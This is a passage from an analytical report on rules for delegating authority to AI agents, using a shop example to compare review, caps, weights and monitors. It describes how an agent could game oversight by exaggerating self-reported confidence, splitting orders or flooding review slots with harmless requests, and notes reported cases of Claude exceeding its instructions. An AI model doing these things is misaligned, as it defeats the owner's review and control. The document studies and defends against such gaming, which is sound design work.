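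A safe default covers situations the rule was not built for. If the available review cannot bring quality up to the target, Azevedo prescribes no delegation until someone improves the agent, improves the review or breaks up the task. Zhang and Zhang apply the same idea to change. Each grant lists the kinds of change under which it remains valid, and any other change suspends it, even if the agent's next action would be within the ceiling. A change in the agent's work can suspend a grant even if the agent stays the same. A coding agent that moves from testing software to releasing it has the same model and tools, but its mistakes now have more serious consequences.

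*Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* instead assumes that a safe policy always exists. In its medical test, a treatment that conflicts with a recorded allergy is unsafe at every degree of authority. If all the sub-agents recommended such a treatment, the method would have no permitted choice. Adding "do nothing" as an option would often fix this, but stopping can also be harmful. For example, an agent that stops after paying for goods but before recording the payment may cause a second payment. The owner therefore has to decide what the safe mode is for each kind of task.

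### The models against the list

In the next table, "proved" includes properties that follow directly from a model's formulas, and "assumed" means that the design requires the property without deriving it. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) requires more test scenarios and a higher pass mark at each higher level of autonomy, and calls this a design axiom, not a theorem. *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026), which moves agents among six levels of authority, also uses weights and thresholds chosen by design rather than calibrated on data. A model not named in a row either does not address that property or offers no proof of it.

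| Property | Proved | Assumed | Fails, and why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Cost rule; Srivastava and Sah; Dixon | Armesto and Kolb; *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)*, through preset caps | None |
| Reliability | Cost rule; Srivastava and Sah; Armesto and Kolb | None | Azevedo: delegation peaks at a success rate of 75%. *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)*: the learned weight on safety can fall when errors become likelier |
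| Agent uncertainty | Upper bound on p; rule for biased agents | None | Average of p: a vaguer prior can earn authority sooner |
| Review capacity | Holding whatever nobody can review | Reid and colleagues | Cost rule: it releases profitable actions that nobody can review. Srivastava and Sah: dearer oversight raises the best level of automation. Bartolucci and Vivo: reviewers approve more drafts unchecked when the queue grows |
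| Splitting | Budget of expected loss | Armesto and Kolb | Cost rule: it judges each part alone. *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)*: the tolerance applies to each decision separately |
| Attenuation | Nested budgets | Sharma and Shah; Zhang and Zhang | None |
| Self-promotion | Zhang and Zhang, up to the ceiling | Azevedo, whose agents do not adapt to review; *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* | Cost rule with self-reported p: small exaggerations pay. Dixon: the AI supplies the probabilities behind its own risk score |
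| Stability | Separate thresholds for granting and withdrawing | *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* | Cost rule: it has a single cut-off. Azevedo: near a perfect record, tiny changes in the estimate move the share sharply |
| Safe default | None | Armesto and Kolb; Azevedo; Zhang and Zhang | Electric Elves with its five-minute limit: when nobody answered, the proxy decided alone |

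With a tolerance of 5% for each decision, a series of fifty independent decisions could satisfy the constraint in *Safe Bilevel Delegation* and still have a 92% chance of including at least one unsafe decision.

The peak in Azevedo's allocation also means that an agent can get more work when the evidence of its reliability is weaker. An agent with a true success rate of 99% would get 30% of the peak share if the estimate of that rate were accurate. With the learning and forgetting rates in Azevedo's example and a starting value of zero, the estimate would settle at 82.5%, and the agent would get 97% of the peak share unless the separate ceiling on authority prevented it.

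### Low cost and scarce reviewers

Some gaps in the table come from models that address only part of the problem. Others are unavoidable, because certain properties conflict with each other or with keeping costs low.

A rule that minimises expected cost cannot have the review-capacity property in general. Take an action that is worth reviewing but would also be profitable without a review, so that

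c/r < pL < v.

The rule sends the action for review when a reviewer is available. Otherwise it releases the action, because releasing it is worth v − pL, which is positive, and holding it is worth nothing. Losing the reviewer therefore raises unreviewed exposure by pL. The shop's exposure is $320 a day when reviewers can check everything the rule sends them, $6,560 with one reviewer and $11,120 with none.

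The cost rule correctly releases the 104 unreviewed orders if the owner's estimates are reliable, but they may not be. The rule also gives managers an incentive to cut review staff, because the wage bill falls and work speeds up while the extra risk stays hidden until something goes wrong. If the excess work had to wait instead, everyone would see from the growing queue that the shop needed more reviewers.

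### Weights and caps

Many rules subtract a penalty for risk from the benefit of an action and let the agent act if

v − w × risk > 0,

where w is a fixed weight. However large w is, an action with a benefit above w × risk goes ahead. A finite weight therefore never sets an absolute limit on risk. Increasing the weight in *Safe Bilevel Delegation* makes an optimal policy safer on average, or at least no less safe, by the exchange argument given earlier. It doesn't guarantee any particular level of safety.

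Trust can outweigh risk in the same way. The score in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* is

0.5 × trust + 0.3 × stability − 0.2 × risk,

with all three inputs between 0 and 1. A fully trusted and stable agent scores 0.6 in the riskiest possible situation. An agent with 0.5 for both trust and stability scores only 0.4 where there is no risk at all.

An owner also can't always find a weight that has the same effect as a cap. The shop's 104 unreviewed orders are all alike, each with a value of $100 and an expected loss of $60. The rule therefore allows all of them if the weight is below 1.67 and none if it is above. A $2,000 cap on total exposure allows 28.

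A cap has the opposite weakness, because it ignores what the shop gives up. It would block the 29th order even if a large customer depended on it. Weights seem better for losses the shop could absorb, since they let the owner trade safety against profit at a consistent rate, but the owner needs a cap for a loss that would close the business.

### Judging actions separately or together

A rule that judges each action by its own features is easy to audit, because anyone with the record of an action can work out what the rule should have decided. But it must treat identical actions identically. After reviewing the changes of bank details, the shop's reviewer has 76 slots left for 180 identical orders. The rule can send all the orders for review, which overloads the reviewer, or none, which leaves every slot empty. Sending each order with a probability of 42% would fill the slots on average,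 but the number sent would vary by about seven either way from day to day. Only a rule that takes account of the other actions can fill the slots exactly. Under Wang and colleagues' pairwise policy, even the order in which a person should answer two questions can depend on a third.

Sharing review across the whole queue makes auditing harder, because the log has to show everything that was waiting at the time. It also gives the agent some control over what gets reviewed. If the agent proposed 76 harmless extra changes of bank details, they would fill all the remaining slots, and the cost rule would release all 180 orders. Reserving some slots for each kind of action would prevent this, but on ordinary days the reviewer might then spend time on less important work.

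### Stability and quick withdrawal

A wide gap between the thresholds for granting and withdrawing authority delays withdrawal, unless the whole gap lies on the granting side. With the gap on that side, the agent loses authority when risk reaches the cut-off and regains it only when risk falls well below that level. Zhang and Zhang's rule similarly lets authority shrink at any time but grow only on specified evidence.

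Withdrawing authority quickly means that good agents sometimes lose it by chance. An agent that gets 0.2% of orders wrong would have a 30-day average above the 0.3125% cut-off about 5% of the time. Quick withdrawal is still worth some instability for the shop, because each unnecessary review of such an agent's orders costs $1.80, while each order that runs without review at an error rate of 3% costs $43.

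### Ignoring the agent and losing its information

A rule that ignores everything the agent reports gives the strictest protection against self-promotion, but it also discards information that only the agent has. Suppose half of the shop's orders have a 5% chance of error, the other half have a 1% chance, and only the agent can tell which are which. Choosing the 76 orders to review at random, rather than from the riskier half, would then add $2,432 a day in expected losses.

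A compromise is to let reports reduce the agent's authority but never increase it. An agent that shares the owner's aims would still flag its doubtful orders, but one that gained from acting alone would stop, and the owner would again be choosing at random.

### Hard limits first, then cost

A two-layer design applies hard limits first, then optimises only among the options that remain. *Safe Bilevel Delegation* caps the degree of authority in high-risk states and optimises below the cap. Sharma and Shah first reject any provider that breaks a hard constraint, such as a rule on where data may be stored, then rank the rest by reliability, speed, cost and other criteria. In Zhang and Zhang's model, a monitor removes any part of the proposed authority that lies outside the ceiling.

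The shop could set hard limits that require a person to review every change of bank details and cap unreviewed exposure at $2,000 a day. Under these limits, the reviewer would check the 20 changes and 76 orders. The agent would release 28 of the remaining orders and hold the other 76. The shop would earn $11,328 a day, $3,040 less than if the agent released all the unreviewed orders and $1,120 more than if it held them all.

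This design removes the conflict between weights and caps, because no benefit can override the hard limits. The agent can still gain something by splitting an order or exaggerating confidence, but it cannot take the total above the cap. The conflict over review capacity is milder but remains, because exposure still rises from $320 to $2,000 as reviewers become scarcer. To prevent this, the owner would have to set the cap at $320 and hold every order that nobody could review.

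The other conflicts remain. A daily cap makes it harder to judge each order separately, because the agent may release the 28th order but not an identical 29th. The owner also has to balance stability against quick withdrawal of authority, and decide how far to rely on the agent's information below the ceiling.

Hard limits can also depend on uncertain estimates. If 6% of orders went wrong instead of 3%, the expected loss on the 28 released orders would be $3,360, and the shop would exceed its cap without noticing. Limiting the total severity avoids this, since the shop cannot lose more than $56,000 on those orders at any error rate.

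The limits should also be prohibitions rather than duties where possible. An agent can obey any number of prohibitions by doing nothing, but it can't always obey both a prohibition and a duty. For example, "never change bank details without a review" and "update bank details within a day" conflict whenever the reviewer is away for longer than a day.

### The premise of enforcement

All these models assume that the agent cannot exceed the limit once the rule has set it. Zhang and Zhang spell out what this requires. They prove that no protected effect, such as a payment or a file change, can fall outside the ceilings set by users if four conditions hold:

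- Every protected effect passes through a monitor.
- The monitor's description of a request covers everything the action will actually do.
- All active and delegated authority lies within a ceiling that a user has set.
- The agent cannot alter the monitor.

The theorem follows because the actual effects lie within the requested effects, which lie within the active authority, which lies within the ceiling. Meeting the four conditions is much harder than proving the theorem. For example, if an update makes a testing tool send its results to an outside server, a request to run it may look the same as before but have different effects. Even when all four conditions hold, the theorem doesn't show that an action is what the user wanted, or that information cannot leak through a combination of permitted effects. Zhang and Zhang have not yet tested the model or measured how often such tool changes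 cause problems in practice.

Instructions alone do not enforce a limit, because an agent can go beyond them. In 2026, Anthropic reported testing a safeguard on 52 real cases in which its model Claude had done so. If the shop's agent holds the log-in to the supplier database, it can change bank details without asking, even if the delegation rule requires approval. The agent cannot skip review by ignoring the rule if the log-in is held instead by a separate gateway that accepts only changes a reviewer has approved.
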